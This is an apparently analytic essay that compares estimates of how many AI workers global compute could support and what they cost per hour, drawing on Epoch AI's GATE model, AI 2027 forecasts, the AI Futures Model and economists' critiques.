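*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, an informal estimate published on a personal website in early 2026, puts the worldwide total at only 6.8 million AI workers. It assumes that each worker produces 100 tokens per second, twelve times the rate that Epoch AI's calculation uses for human thinking. It also describes the workers as having a 40-hour week but counts only those the chips could run at once. Sharing the chips between shifts would raise the total to about 28 million.

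### Agents on the chips shipped through 2027

All of these estimates measure hardware mainly by how much arithmetic it can do. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, started instead from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need and that limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They used projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many Nvidia GB300 chips or equivalents could be built, then multiplied this by the number of agents each chip could serve. They counted an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code or Codex.

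Li and Bye estimate that 33 to 171 million agents could run at once on leading models. Since an agent can work all 168 hours of the week, they equate this to the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is cheaper to run, the same hardware could support about 1.9 billion agents, enough to work as many hours as 8 billion employees. The choice of model changes the count at least elevenfold. Anyone forecasting when AI could replace the world's remote workers has to decide whether the work needs the best model available or a cheaper one would do, and for many jobs nobody knows yet.

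These totals measure hours of running time, whereas Epoch AI's 7 million measured completed work. An agent may take a few minutes to finish a task that would take a person all day, or it may spend all day on the task and fail. Speed also affects how useful a fleet is. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. That equals the thinking time of 50 million copies at human speed, but the faster copies would be better for research in which each step depends on the one before.

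Counting chips by their arithmetic performance may also miss some of the growth in capacity. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that capacity for running agents grew nearly twice as much as 8-bit computing power, which grew 2.6-fold.

Demand may be too low to use all the available chips. Li and Bye calculate that if 20% of the hardware served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6–5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if it kept growing fivefold each year. Unless customers find much more work for AI or prices fall, many of the agents that the chips could support will never run.

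## GATE, 2025: running compute as an investment choice inside an economy

Li and Bye took the supply of chips as given and asked whether customers would pay to use them all. In practice supply and demand depend on each other, because manufacturers build more chips when the work those chips can do is valuable. Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), calculates both together. It imagines a "social planner" who runs the world economy and decides each year how much of the world's output to invest in AI and how to divide the available computing power between training AI and running it.

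GATE's planner maximizes people's consumption over time, with less weight on later years. It therefore does not replace a worker with an AI if the AI's compute could produce more elsewhere than the freed worker could. Price parity results from these choices, so GATE's definition of automation does not include a rule that an AI must cost less than the person it replaces.

### From investment to chips

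The planner can spend on chips, on research into better chips or better algorithms, and on ordinary capital such as factories. Households consume the rest. In 2025, when the simulation starts, a dollar's worth of chips performs 10¹⁸ FLOP a year, and 30% of the chip stock wears out each year.

Davidson left out the effect of demand on chip prices. GATE includes it as an adjustment cost:

Spending = Q ÷ (χ × a × H) × ((1 + a × g)^χ − 1)

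Q is existing computing capacity in FLOP per year, H is the FLOP per year that a dollar buys, and g is new capacity as a fraction of Q. The constant a, 2 years by default, reflects the time needed to build a chip factory. The exponent χ determines how steeply costs rise, and its default of 4 is a judgement.

With these defaults, adding 10% to the world's capacity in a year costs 1.3 times the list price of the chips, and adding 100% costs ten times the list price. If χ is 3 or 5, the ends of its suggested range, adding 100% costs 4 or 24 times the list price, respectively. The formula also counts replacements as new capacity, so replacing the 30% of chips that wear out costs 2.3 times the list price, which seems odd for an industry already working at that scale.

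### What training buys

GATE measures effective compute relative to 2025 algorithms, and the planner divides it each year:

Training compute + running compute ≤ effective compute

GATE adds all compute allocated to training to a single run that never ends. Real developers start new runs, but compute grows so quickly in the simulation that the latest years account for most of the total anyway.

The size of this run determines the share of tasks AI can do. The share starts at 10%, begins to rise at about 4 × 10³⁰ effective FLOP, and reaches 100% at about 3 × 10³⁶. The upper figure is based on Cotra's report. Between those points, every tenfold increase in effective FLOP adds about 15 percentage points. The tasks include physical work, and Epoch AI doesn't specify which ones AI can do first.

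GATE also includes the training–runtime trade-off. By default, running compute can increase by up to 100,000-fold, and each hundredfold increase makes up for a tenfold shortfall in training. AI can therefore do tasks that would normally need a training run up to 316 times larger than the largest so far. Once the largest run reaches 10³⁴ FLOP, AI can do every task, although the work is then very expensive.

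### How much compute each worker needs

GATE ranks tasks from the easiest, at *i* = 0, to the hardest, at *i* = 1. The effective FLOP needed each year to replace one worker is:

Runtime requirement = penalty × 10^(15 + 9*i*)

Penalty = (training compute the task needs ÷ largest training run)²

The penalty is 1 if the training run is large enough for the task. The table gives the minimum requirement in that case and the cost of buying enough chips for one worker at the 2025 list price.

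| Position of task | Effective FLOP per year | Effective FLOP/s | Chips for one worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10⁷ | 0.1 cents |
| 20% | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁹ | 6 cents |
| 50% | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 10¹² | $32 |
| 80% | 1.6 × 10²² | 5 × 10¹⁴ | $16,000 |
| Hardest | 10²⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁶ | $1 million |

The figure for the easiest task comes from optical character recognition, one of the first tasks that computers took over. An early network for reading handwritten digits needed up to about a million FLOP per character. At 20 characters a second, that comes to 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a year, which Erdil and colleagues round up to 10¹⁵. For the hardest task, they start from Carlsmith's estimate for the brain of 3 × 10²² FLOP a year and raise it by one to two orders of magnitude because the brain is so efficient. They allow for the easiest-task figure to be off by a factor of 100 in either direction,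 and for a similar error in the gap between the easiest and hardest tasks.

At the top of its range, GATE's requirement is about twice the 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in Davidson's simulation, but halfway up it is about a thousand times lower than Davidson's. The comparison is rough because the two models use different base years for algorithms. Most of the difference, though, arises because GATE draws a straight line, on a logarithmic scale, between a digit reader and a brain. It has no anchor points between the two, where most jobs fall.

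A million dollars' worth of chips that wear out at 30% a year costs $300,000 annually before electricity, adjustment costs and interest. That is $150 for each of the 2,000 hours a person might work in a year. Using AI for the hardest work would therefore be too expensive for most employers in 2025, even if the AI already existed and were fully trained.

The penalty means an AI needs far more compute to run when it first becomes able to do a task. When the largest training run reaches 10³⁴ FLOP and AI can do everything, replacing one worker on the hardest task takes 10²⁹ effective FLOP a year. At 2025 prices and with 2025 algorithms, that would require $100 billion worth of chips. Replacing all 3.6 billion workers would take about 7 × 10³⁶ FLOP a year, 700 times as much as the training run. If the planner keeps training until the largest run reaches 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, replacing the same workforce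 takes only about 2 × 10³² FLOP a year.

GATE's dates for "full automation" are easy to misread. Potlogea and Ho (2025) explain in a footnote to *AI and explosive growth redux* that the term means AI can do every task, even if people still do some of them.

### When a task passes from people to machines

Human and AI workers are perfect substitutes on any task that AI can do:

Work done on a task = human workers + (running compute assigned to it ÷ runtime requirement)

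GATE combines the tasks using the same kind of bottleneck formula as Davidson, with ρ at −0.65.

Suppose a task needs 10²² effective FLOP a year for each worker, and that a person now doing it could produce $40,000 a year elsewhere. If the same compute could produce $100,000 a year on some other task, the planner leaves this one to people. As the stock of chips grows, the planner runs out of such valuable uses. Once the next best use of the compute is worth only $30,000, the planner moves the task to AI. In general, AI replaces people on a task when:

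Value of a unit of compute × runtime requirement < value of a person's time elsewhere

In a competitive market, the left side would be the AI's running cost and the right side the wage, so the switch would happen when the two are equal. *GATE* doesn't report wages, prices or interest rates, which Erdil and colleagues list among its limitations. But a planner implicitly makes a comparison like this whenever it gets the most output from limited compute and labour.

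However, the program that solves the model may leave out part of it. The program spreads human workers evenly over the "non-automated" tasks. If those are the tasks AI can't do, people leave a task as soon as AI can do it, which is when the penalty is highest. The model's equations would let people stay until AI became cheaper.

### Why wages follow the price of compute

The condition above has a changing price on each side. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, analyses how they move in a simpler model where AI can eventually do all work, given enough compute. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds that wages tend towards the cost of the compute needed to replace the worker:

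Wage = value of a unit of compute × compute needed to do the person's work

If AI already does some of every kind of work the economy needs to grow, a person who does a job that would otherwise take 10¹⁵ FLOP/s frees that much compute for something else. No employer would pay more than that compute is worth, since it could run the AI instead, and competition between employers would stop the wage from falling below that value. People who can do several tasks would specialise in the one that would take AI the most compute, because that saves the most.

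Restrepo makes an exception for work that growth doesn't depend on, possibly including crafts and hospitality. People may keep this work indefinitely, but only because it pays less than the compute needed to automate it would cost.

An AI that costs $100 an hour is no threat to an accountant who earns $40 an hour. If cheaper compute lowers the AI's cost to $40, the two cost an employer the same. If the AI's cost then falls to $10, and AI can also do everything else the accountant is trained for, the accountant's wage falls to $10 too. A forecaster who still used the old $40 wage would conclude that the AI cost a quarter as much as a person, but an employer would save nothing by switching.

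The path to this point depends on what limits automation. If chips are scarce, AI takes over a task only when its cost has fallen to the wage, and wages change gradually. If algorithms are the constraint, AI may already be far cheaper than people when it first becomes able to do a task. Wages can then drop suddenly, and they must for workers who have no other tasks to move to. A new algorithm can also raise the value of compute, because the same chips can now be used for more valuable work.

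Restrepo finds that if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages are at least as high as before AGI, because people could always set up a separate economy without it and earn what they used to. But wages stop rising with output, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero as compute grows. These results apply to the long run and assume competitive markets and a supply of compute that grows regardless of the return on it.

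In GATE, people can move to any task by default. Once AI can do every task, they should therefore end up on the hardest one, and their wage should approach the cost of the 10²⁴ effective FLOP a year that AI needs to do it. Raising that requirement tenfold would make the eventual wage ten times higher relative to the price of compute. In a forecast with a fixed $40 wage, the same change would make the AI too expensive.

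### Growth of 23% in 2027

GATE's planner anticipates years in advance that chips able to earn a worker's wage will be an extremely good investment. People earn roughly $50 trillion a year worldwide, so bringing full automation forward even slightly is worth an enormous amount. In the default run described by Potlogea and Ho, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output, and output grows by 23% in 2027.

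Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that announced the model three months earlier, put the initial investment at 20% of world output and called that level unrealistic. It reported growth during automation of 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. Even with conservative assumptions, the world could gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

Growth passes 20% a year when AI has automated only about 30% of tasks, which surprised Potlogea and Ho. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. If AI workers are unlimited on the automated tasks and people spread themselves over the rest, GATE's default settings imply:

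Combined labour is proportional to (1 − share of tasks automated)^(−2.54)

Going from 10% to 30% automated then multiplies combined labour by 1.9 and output by 1.5, before any increase in capital. If this took two years, output would grow by about 23% a year. The match with GATE's figure for 2027 is partly luck, since the simulation has a limited number of AI workers and a changing stock of capital. But the calculation shows that even strong bottlenecks allow very fast growth if AI takes over another fifth of the economy's tasks in two years.

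Potlogea and Ho consider the 23% figure "far too aggressive to be plausible". To slow the model down, Epoch AI added three optional frictions:

- An "R&D wedge" reduces the return to research, because the firm that pays for an invention captures only part of its value.
- Investor uncertainty makes the planner unsure how much AI will be able to automate. In the published test, there was a 50% chance that it would never get past 30% of tasks.
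- Labour frictions stop people from moving to another task when AI takes over theirs.

The R&D wedge alone hardly changes the initial investment. Adding investor uncertainty reduces it from 24% to about 15% of world output, still far above actual spending. With all three frictions, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks and still exceeds 30% around full automation.

The adjustment cost affects the running cost more than these frictions do, because it directly changes the price of chips. With χ at 5, a planner who wants to double the world's capacity in a year pays more than twice as much as with the default. That should delay when AI becomes worth using on the harder tasks, but Erdil and colleagues give no results for other values of χ.

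GATE doesn't report what happens when the runtime settings change, but its equations give some idea. If the minimum requirement for one automated task rises tenfold, the planner assigns about 2.5 times as much compute to that task, because a shortage on one task holds back all the others. The number of AI workers on that task therefore falls to a quarter of its previous level, rather than a tenth.

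The exchange rate between training and running compute probably has a larger effect on the date. By default, a hundredfold increase in running compute makes up for a tenfold shortfall in training compute. If a tenfold increase were enough, AI could do every task after a training run of 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, about 300 times smaller than in the default. If it took a 10,000-fold increase, the run would need 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. In every case, the hardest work would at first need 100,000 times its minimum running compute, so a more favorable exchange rate brings forward the date when AI *can* do everything more than it brings forward the date when AI is worth using.

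### Whether running compute makes a difference

In *Comments from Ryan*, a review for Epoch AI, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked whether including inference compute in the model made any difference. With the default values, it seems to make almost none for easy tasks, because GATE starts with 10²⁸ effective FLOP a year for running AI, roughly 8,000 times what it would take to match a tenth of the world's workforce on the tasks already automated. But it makes a large difference for tasks that AI has only just become able to do, where the penalty can raise the compute needed 100,000-fold.

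Greenblatt's main objection was that the model in effect leaves out AIs that are much faster or better than people. He found that even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median forecast. He also noted that the model allocates no compute to research experiments, which he believed used more compute than either training or useful inference. If he is right, fewer chips are available to run AI workers than in the simulation, at least while research continues.

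The economist Ben Golub, who also reviewed the paper, found it unclear how inference costs depend on model size. Larger models generally cost more per token, yet in GATE a larger training run makes AI workers cheaper on hard tasks. This could be right if a larger model solves a problem in far fewer steps, but Golub wanted the paper to explain the mechanism and support it with numbers.

The easy tasks raise a similar problem. Erdil and colleagues assume that the most advanced AI does all the automated work, and they expect this simplification to matter little. But a model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce one token, thousands of times the compute GATE assigns to one second of the easiest work. Employers could match GATE's lowest compute requirements only by using small, specialised programs.

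### Economists' doubts and Epoch AI's response

In the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at around one in a thousand, and reading the GATE paper barely changed their minds. Benzell argued that even if AGI arrived immediately, only about a quarter of work could be done without new physical equipment, and that AI would have to take over practically all of that quarter within two years to produce such growth. GATE assumes that an AI can replace a person in any job without a robot, so its running costs leave out the machinery that a large part of the world's work would need.

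They also tried different settings in the online version. Narrowing the range of training compute over which automation happens delayed the surge in growth from 2027 to 2028. With the most pessimistic settings Benzell could enter, the world economy still grew by 10% in 2030. He thought a useful planning tool should at least allow for a future without a takeoff.

Benzell and Fradkin were less critical of how GATE treats running compute. Benzell called its way of counting AI workers the best version of this idea he had seen. He objected most to the planner, because real saving depends on governments, people's ages and who receives the income. He would have preferred a savings rate that users could set. This matters for running costs because a planner who invests a quarter of world output in AI builds up chips much faster than real investors would. With less investment, compute would stay scarce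 for longer, and people would keep doing more of the tasks that take AI a lot of compute.

In their June 2025 response, Potlogea and Ho accepted that they couldn't fully explain the gap between investment in GATE and actual investment. They suggested that firms might expect regulation or heavy taxes, that robots might be expensive, or that investors might know something the model leaves out. They still took the result as some evidence that the world was investing too little in AI. They noted that GATE was criticised from both sides, by some for its missing bottlenecks and by others for its lack of a runaway improvement in software. They concluded that neither confident belief in explosive growth nor confident scepticism about it was justified.

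Their case for moderate confidence is reasonable, but the robustness they report is weaker evidence than it sounds, because every variation they describe still lets AI become capable of all tasks given enough compute, and none tests a higher running cost. Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional forecasts, more useful for understanding how automation might unfold than for predicting growth in a particular year.

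## AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model: cost and speed conditions in research-automation milestones

AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. In it, a leading company automates its coding in March 2027 and then the rest of its AI research. The forecast behind the scenario sets a much stricter cost condition than price parity, even though automating research inside one company takes far fewer AI workers than automating the whole economy.

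AI 2027's first milestone requires a company's AIs to do hundreds of times the work of all its engineers using a twentieth of its compute. In December 2025, the AI Futures Model adopted a much weaker condition, which an AI might meet even if it cost more than the people it replaced.

### The superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts when the "superhuman coder" will arrive. With 5% of its compute budget, an AI company could run 30 times as many of these AI agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent would, on average, finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

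The tasks include implementing experiments in any researcher's area of expertise, but not deciding which experiments to run, a skill AI researchers call "research taste". Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to have at least as much research taste as the median researcher at a leading company, though their definition doesn't require any.

Speed here means how quickly an agent finishes tasks, so it doesn't have to write or think 30 times as fast as a person if it can finish in fewer steps. The 5% is roughly what the forecasters expected a company to spend on research automation by then. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* shortens the definition to an AI that is faster than the best human coder and cheap enough "to run lots of copies", which sounds far less demanding.

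The company's size implies a price, though the definition doesn't include one. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, Anthropic was spending on computing at a rate of almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose a company with that budget has 1,000 research engineers, who each cost $1 million a year, or $500 an hour.

1. The company can spend 5% of $40 billion, or $2 billion a year, on running the agents.
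2. It needs 30,000 agents, which work about 263 million hours a year if they never stop.
3. Each agent can therefore cost at most $7.60 an hour.
4. In that hour the agent does 30 hours of the best engineer's work, so an hour of engineering can cost at most 25 cents.

That is about a two-thousandth of the wage. If AI labor cost the same as human labor, the same $2 billion would buy the work of 2,000 engineers, which would be a huge help to a company that has 1,000. But a superhuman coder has to supply the work of 900,000 engineers, not counting the extra hours it works on nights and weekends.

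As a formula:

Maximum cost per hour of engineering = (5% × yearly compute budget) ÷ (900 × number of engineers × 8,760 hours)

The limit depends on the company's budget, so it loosens as the company buys more chips. AI 2027 put the leading company's compute at around 500,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025, rising to 15–20 million by the end of 2027. The table still assumes 1,000 engineers and a rental price of $2 an hour per H100-equivalent.

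| Company's compute, in H100-equivalents | Chips per agent | Maximum cost per hour of engineering |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (early 2025) | 0.8 | 6 cents |
| 2.3 million (what $40 billion a year would rent) | 3.8 | 25 cents |
| 15 million (end of 2027) | 25 | $1.67 |

The same AI could fail the test in 2025 and pass it in 2027 without becoming cheaper to run. Even in the last row of the table, the company has less than one chip for each engineer's worth of work. At realistic efficiency, that fraction of a chip provides less computation than Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

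### The cost-and-speed gap

Lifland and Jurkovic first forecast when AI could code at the same cost and speed as people, then added time for it to become cheaper and faster. The earlier capability milestones therefore already include price parity, and the added time covers only the stricter condition.

AI 2027's more detailed method starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It estimates when an AI would score about as well as the best person could in eight hours, without using more compute than that person's wages would buy. It then adds seven gaps, each measured in months of progress at the 2024 rate. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch made their own estimates.

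| Gap to close | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Larger codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to the company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| **Cost and speed** | **6.9** | **6** | **13.5** |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |
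| Cost and speed as a share of the sum | 16% | 18% | 18% |

The forecasters disagreed widely about the total but assigned almost the same share of it to the cost-and-speed gap. These shares are approximate because the simulation combines whole probability distributions, which are wide. Lifland's 80% range for the gap, for example, runs from one month to four years.

Lifland based his estimate on how quickly the price of a given level of performance had been falling. Epoch AI had found declines between 9-fold and 900-fold a year across benchmarks, with a median of 50-fold. On RE-Bench, cost had fallen roughly 10-fold in four months between two versions of one model, though Lifland discounted this as unusually fast. FutureSearch calculated that a 30-fold reduction would take about 10.5 months at Epoch AI's median rate.

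Jurkovic's examples suggested a slower decline in cost, of about tenfold a year. At that rate, a thirtyfold reduction would take 18 months, three times Jurkovic's estimate for the gap. But Jurkovic also thought developers might keep running costs low throughout, in which case the first capable system would already be cheap. If they didn't, Jurkovic's best guess was that the system would need to become 10 to 100 times cheaper just to cost less per hour than an engineer. That reduction belongs in the earlier gaps, since those already require human-level cost.

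The gap is shorter in calendar time because AI would already be speeding up research. Lifland expected a superhuman coder to make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast as people could alone, and Jurkovic expected 5.5 times. With Lifland's central values, overall AI progress would be two to three times its 2024 rate while the company closed the gap, so the 6.9 months would shrink to about two and a half. A bug in the published code exaggerated the early speedups and shortened the gap further. Lifland and Jurkovic later estimated that the bug had shifted the median date by about nine months, more than the entire cost-and-speed gap.

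They also found a mistake in Lifland's reasoning about the gap. The definition requires 30 times as many agents, each working 30 times as fast, but he had estimated how long AI would take to become 30 times cheaper and 30 times faster. If an AI learns to do a task with a thirtieth of the tokens, the task costs a thirtieth as much and takes a thirtieth of the time, which meets both of his conditions. But the same chips still run the same number of agents, and running 30 times as many requires another thirtyfold saving.

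The correction, added in December 2025, combines the cost and speed requirements into a 27,000-fold increase in parallel labour. This figure is 30 × 30², because the correction treats doubling every worker's speed as equivalent to having four times as many workers. Closing the gap would take 0.7 years on the RE-Bench trend or 1.9 years on Epoch AI's. If Lifland's other estimates stay the same, cost and speed account for between 20% and 39% of the total, instead of 16%.

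Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method extends the trend in METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Lifland and Jurkovic shortened this method's cost-and-speed adjustment to four months because the AIs in METR's tests were already perhaps five to ten times cheaper than people on average, and about five times faster.

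### What replaced the condition in December 2025

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has a different main milestone, the "automated coder". A company that had this AI today could dismiss all its human coders, run the AI on up to 5% of its compute, and still progress as fast as it would with only human coders and no AI. This definition keeps a limit on the compute budget but drops the earlier requirement for 30 times as many agents at 30 times the speed.

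Under the new definition, the company in the earlier example can spend $2 billion a year to replace 1,000 engineers, or $1,000 per hour of engineering, which is twice the engineers' $500 wage. The old definition allowed 25 cents an hour. For a company with 500,000 chips, the new limit would be about $220 an hour, below the engineers' wage. Whether the condition is stricter or looser than price parity therefore depends on how much compute the company has per engineer.

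To reach the later "superhuman AI researcher" milestone, an AI must also match the best human researcher's research taste, using another 1% of the company's compute. The AI Futures Project chose a smaller share for this than for coding because companies currently spend more human labour on coding than on choosing experiments.

The model also includes a milestone for the wider economy, called "top-human-expert-dominating AI". Such an AI must be able to do 95% of remote jobs in the United States, but it only has to be able to do any tenth of them at once, using half the country's AI compute. Davidson's definition of full automation, by contrast, required enough chips to replace everyone.

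None of these definitions includes a wage. Running costs enter the simulation through the amount of work that AI coders can do with their share of the chips:

Labour on a task = human coders + (compute running AIs on the task × work done per unit of compute)

The last term, the inverse of the runtime requirement, is zero until AI can do the task and then rises as effective compute grows. AI coders therefore become cheaper to run throughout the simulation, which has no separate period of months for closing a cost gap.

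The model combines the coding tasks using the same kind of bottleneck formula as Davidson's, but with ρ set to −2, so tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest even more. It takes the square root of total coding labour, because a hundred coders don't finish a project a hundred times as fast as one. It then combines the result with the compute available for experiments and multiplies that by the company's research taste.

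### Forecasts in 2026

The table shows the median forecasts of Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the scenario's authors. They include adjustments for factors outside the models.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

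The dates moved later between the first two rows of the table even though the milestone became easier, so the forecasters' views had changed by more than the table shows. With Lifland's settings, the new model's median date for the automated coder was late 2030, while a run with every input at its median reached the old superhuman coder milestone in December 2031. The difference roughly indicates how much time the superhuman coder's stricter conditions add, though the two dates were calculated differently.

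News reports exaggerated the change in the forecasts by comparing the new medians with 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that 2027 had been the forecasters' most likely single year, not their median.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the earlier dates in the April 2026 forecasts mainly to faster progress on METR's tests. Kokotajlo also lowered from three years to one his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, because a new Claude model had impressed him. Neither change was related to running costs.

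The update also describes the milestone differently, as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This wording sets no limit on compute, so a company that spent a fifth of its budget on AI coders could reach the milestone if it valued their work more than its engineers'. Cost still matters, but only as one of the things the company would consider.

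By August 2026 the forecasters preferred to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. Kokotajlo estimated it at 2, expected the gain above 1 to double every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. At that rate, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so an automated coder would arrive around May 2028. In the full model, progress speeds up along the way, and a reader of AI Futures Project's update quoted its median for this method as October 2027, with an 80% range from November 2026 to May 2031.

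Another reader objected that an AI could make engineers 20 times faster and still be useless without them. The reply was that AI would take over coding gradually, so the speedup should indicate how close AI is to doing all the work. That seems reasonable for routine coding, but less so if a few tasks still require engineers.

The forecasters also extrapolated from the leading company's revenue. AI Futures Project acknowledges that revenue depends partly on profit margins and on how much compute the company uses to serve customers. A company could earn more by moving chips from research to serving customers without getting closer to an automated coder.

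Running costs are a small source of uncertainty compared with the time-horizon trend. Even the corrected cost-and-speed gap is only one or two years, whereas METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that a single assumption about how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last could move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049.

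### Experiments and AI workers on the same chips

AI researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments, which also need chips. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the parts of a process that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. If coding and waiting for experiments each take half of a project's time, instant coding only doubles the project's speed. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* criticises the AI 2027 scenario on these grounds.

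Running costs matter because AI coders and experiments use the same chips. AI 2027 projects that in late 2027 the leading company will use 5–10% of its compute to run research AIs and 35% for experiments. If each AI needed ten times as much compute, running the same number would take 50% of the company's chips instead of 5%. The company would have to take the extra chips from experiments, training or paying customers, or run fewer AI coders.

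The original timelines model counted only labour as an input to better software. The AI Futures Model adds experiment compute and limits how much extra coders can help. With unlimited coding labour, research would go between 2 and about 200 times faster, depending on the setting. The following table uses 20, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, and keeps experiment compute and research taste fixed.

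| Coding labour | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.5 times |
| 100 times | 2.1 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.9 times |
| 27,000 times (superhuman coder) | 4.3 times |
| Unlimited | 20 times |

Once a company has 1,000 times its original coding labour, it gains little by adding more. Doubling the AI coders' share of its compute from 5% to 10%, while cutting experiments from 35% to 30%, would speed up research by only about 1%. The superhuman coder's cost condition therefore requires far more labour than a company could use productively, unless the company also finds better ways to use its experiments.

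The scenario's defenders expect smarter researchers to use compute more efficiently. Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, argues this in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. According to a reply to the Amdahl's law essay, compute bottlenecks could be very important, but better taste and perfect implementation could make a fixed amount of compute more than 100 times as useful. This estimate is based on the best employee using compute perhaps ten times as well as the median one. An AI that was two such tenfold gaps ahead of the best employee would use compute 10², or 100, times as well as that employee.

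The AI Futures Project's estimates imply a smaller gain. Its forecasters mostly estimate that the best researchers get about four times as much from each experiment as the median researcher, which would make the same hypothetical AI 16 (4²) times better than the best person. This is still a large improvement. Lifland adds that a company with abundant AI labour could move into research that needs fewer experiments, a possibility the model leaves out.

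AI Futures Project compared the two models and found that including experiment compute accounted for about one year of the five-year delay in the superhuman coder's predicted arrival. In August 2026, the forecasters also began simulating the training run needed to turn better algorithms into a better model. Including this run uses more of the company's compute and makes very fast progress less likely.

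Their reply works better for later milestones than for the superhuman coder, which only has to implement experiments that someone else has chosen. A superhuman coder could save some compute by writing more efficient code with fewer bugs, but most of the expected savings depend on choosing better experiments, which the milestone's definition doesn't require.

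## What an hour of AI work costs, measured against the assumptions

Cotra and Davidson had to guess how much computation replacing a worker would take, because no AI could yet do much of anyone's job. By 2026 AI agents were completing software tasks that take people many hours, and testers had recorded what some of this work cost. One copy of a leading model uses very roughly a hundredth of the computation Carlsmith estimated for the brain, and it is often cheaper than a person on the tasks it can do. But the cost depends so much on the task's difficulty and the quality of the result that a single runtime requirement no longer describes these systems well.

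### One copy of a model at work

Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, has 32 billion active parameters and generates about 35 tokens a second, according to Epoch AI. At two FLOP per active parameter for each token, it uses about 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

The simple figure leaves out attention, the part of the computation that relates each new token to everything the model has already read. Epoch AI's method implies that attention roughly doubles the total when Kimi is working with 8,500 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, which a coding session can easily reach, the total is about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Agents also read far more than they write. Epoch AI assumes that they read 25 tokens for each one they write, and that about four-fifths of those 25 are stored from earlier steps and take little compute to reuse. The model must still process about five new tokens for each one it writes, which multiplies the simple figure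 by about six.

Developers of the leading closed models don't publish the models' sizes. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi, and guesses that about half of OpenAI's price is margin while Kimi sells at close to cost. If serving costs are proportional to active parameters, GPT-5.5 would have about 120 billion active parameters and use about 8 × 10¹² FLOP/s at the same speed. Newer models could be much larger or smaller. I would be wary of any estimate more precise than 10¹³ FLOP/s, give or take a factor of ten.

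 That is a hundredth of Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ and a thousandth of Cotra's 10¹⁶.

One copy isn't the same as one worker, though. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an hour of human work may need only a fraction of an hour of running time. Some agents also run many copies at once. Counting tokens per task avoids comparing speeds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives a rough figure of millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour.

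Suppose the task would take a person an hour and takes an AI 3 million tokens, at 2.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP each. Averaged over that hour, the AI uses 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or about 4 × 10¹³ if four-fifths of the tokens are stored ones that need almost no computation. Epoch AI's count of OpenAI's digital workers implied nearly the same figure.

The table shows these figures in dollars, assuming an H100 rents for $3 an hour and performs 2 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s, a tenth of its peak.

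| Runtime figure | FLOP/s | H100s | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of a leading model | 10¹³ | 0.05 | 15 cents |
| Hour-long software task, from tokens | 4 × 10¹³ | 0.2 | 60 cents |
| Carlsmith's brain estimate | 10¹⁵ | 5 | $15 |
| Cotra's transformative model | 10¹⁶ | 50 | $150 |
| Davidson's AGI, per hour of human work | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 250 | $750 |

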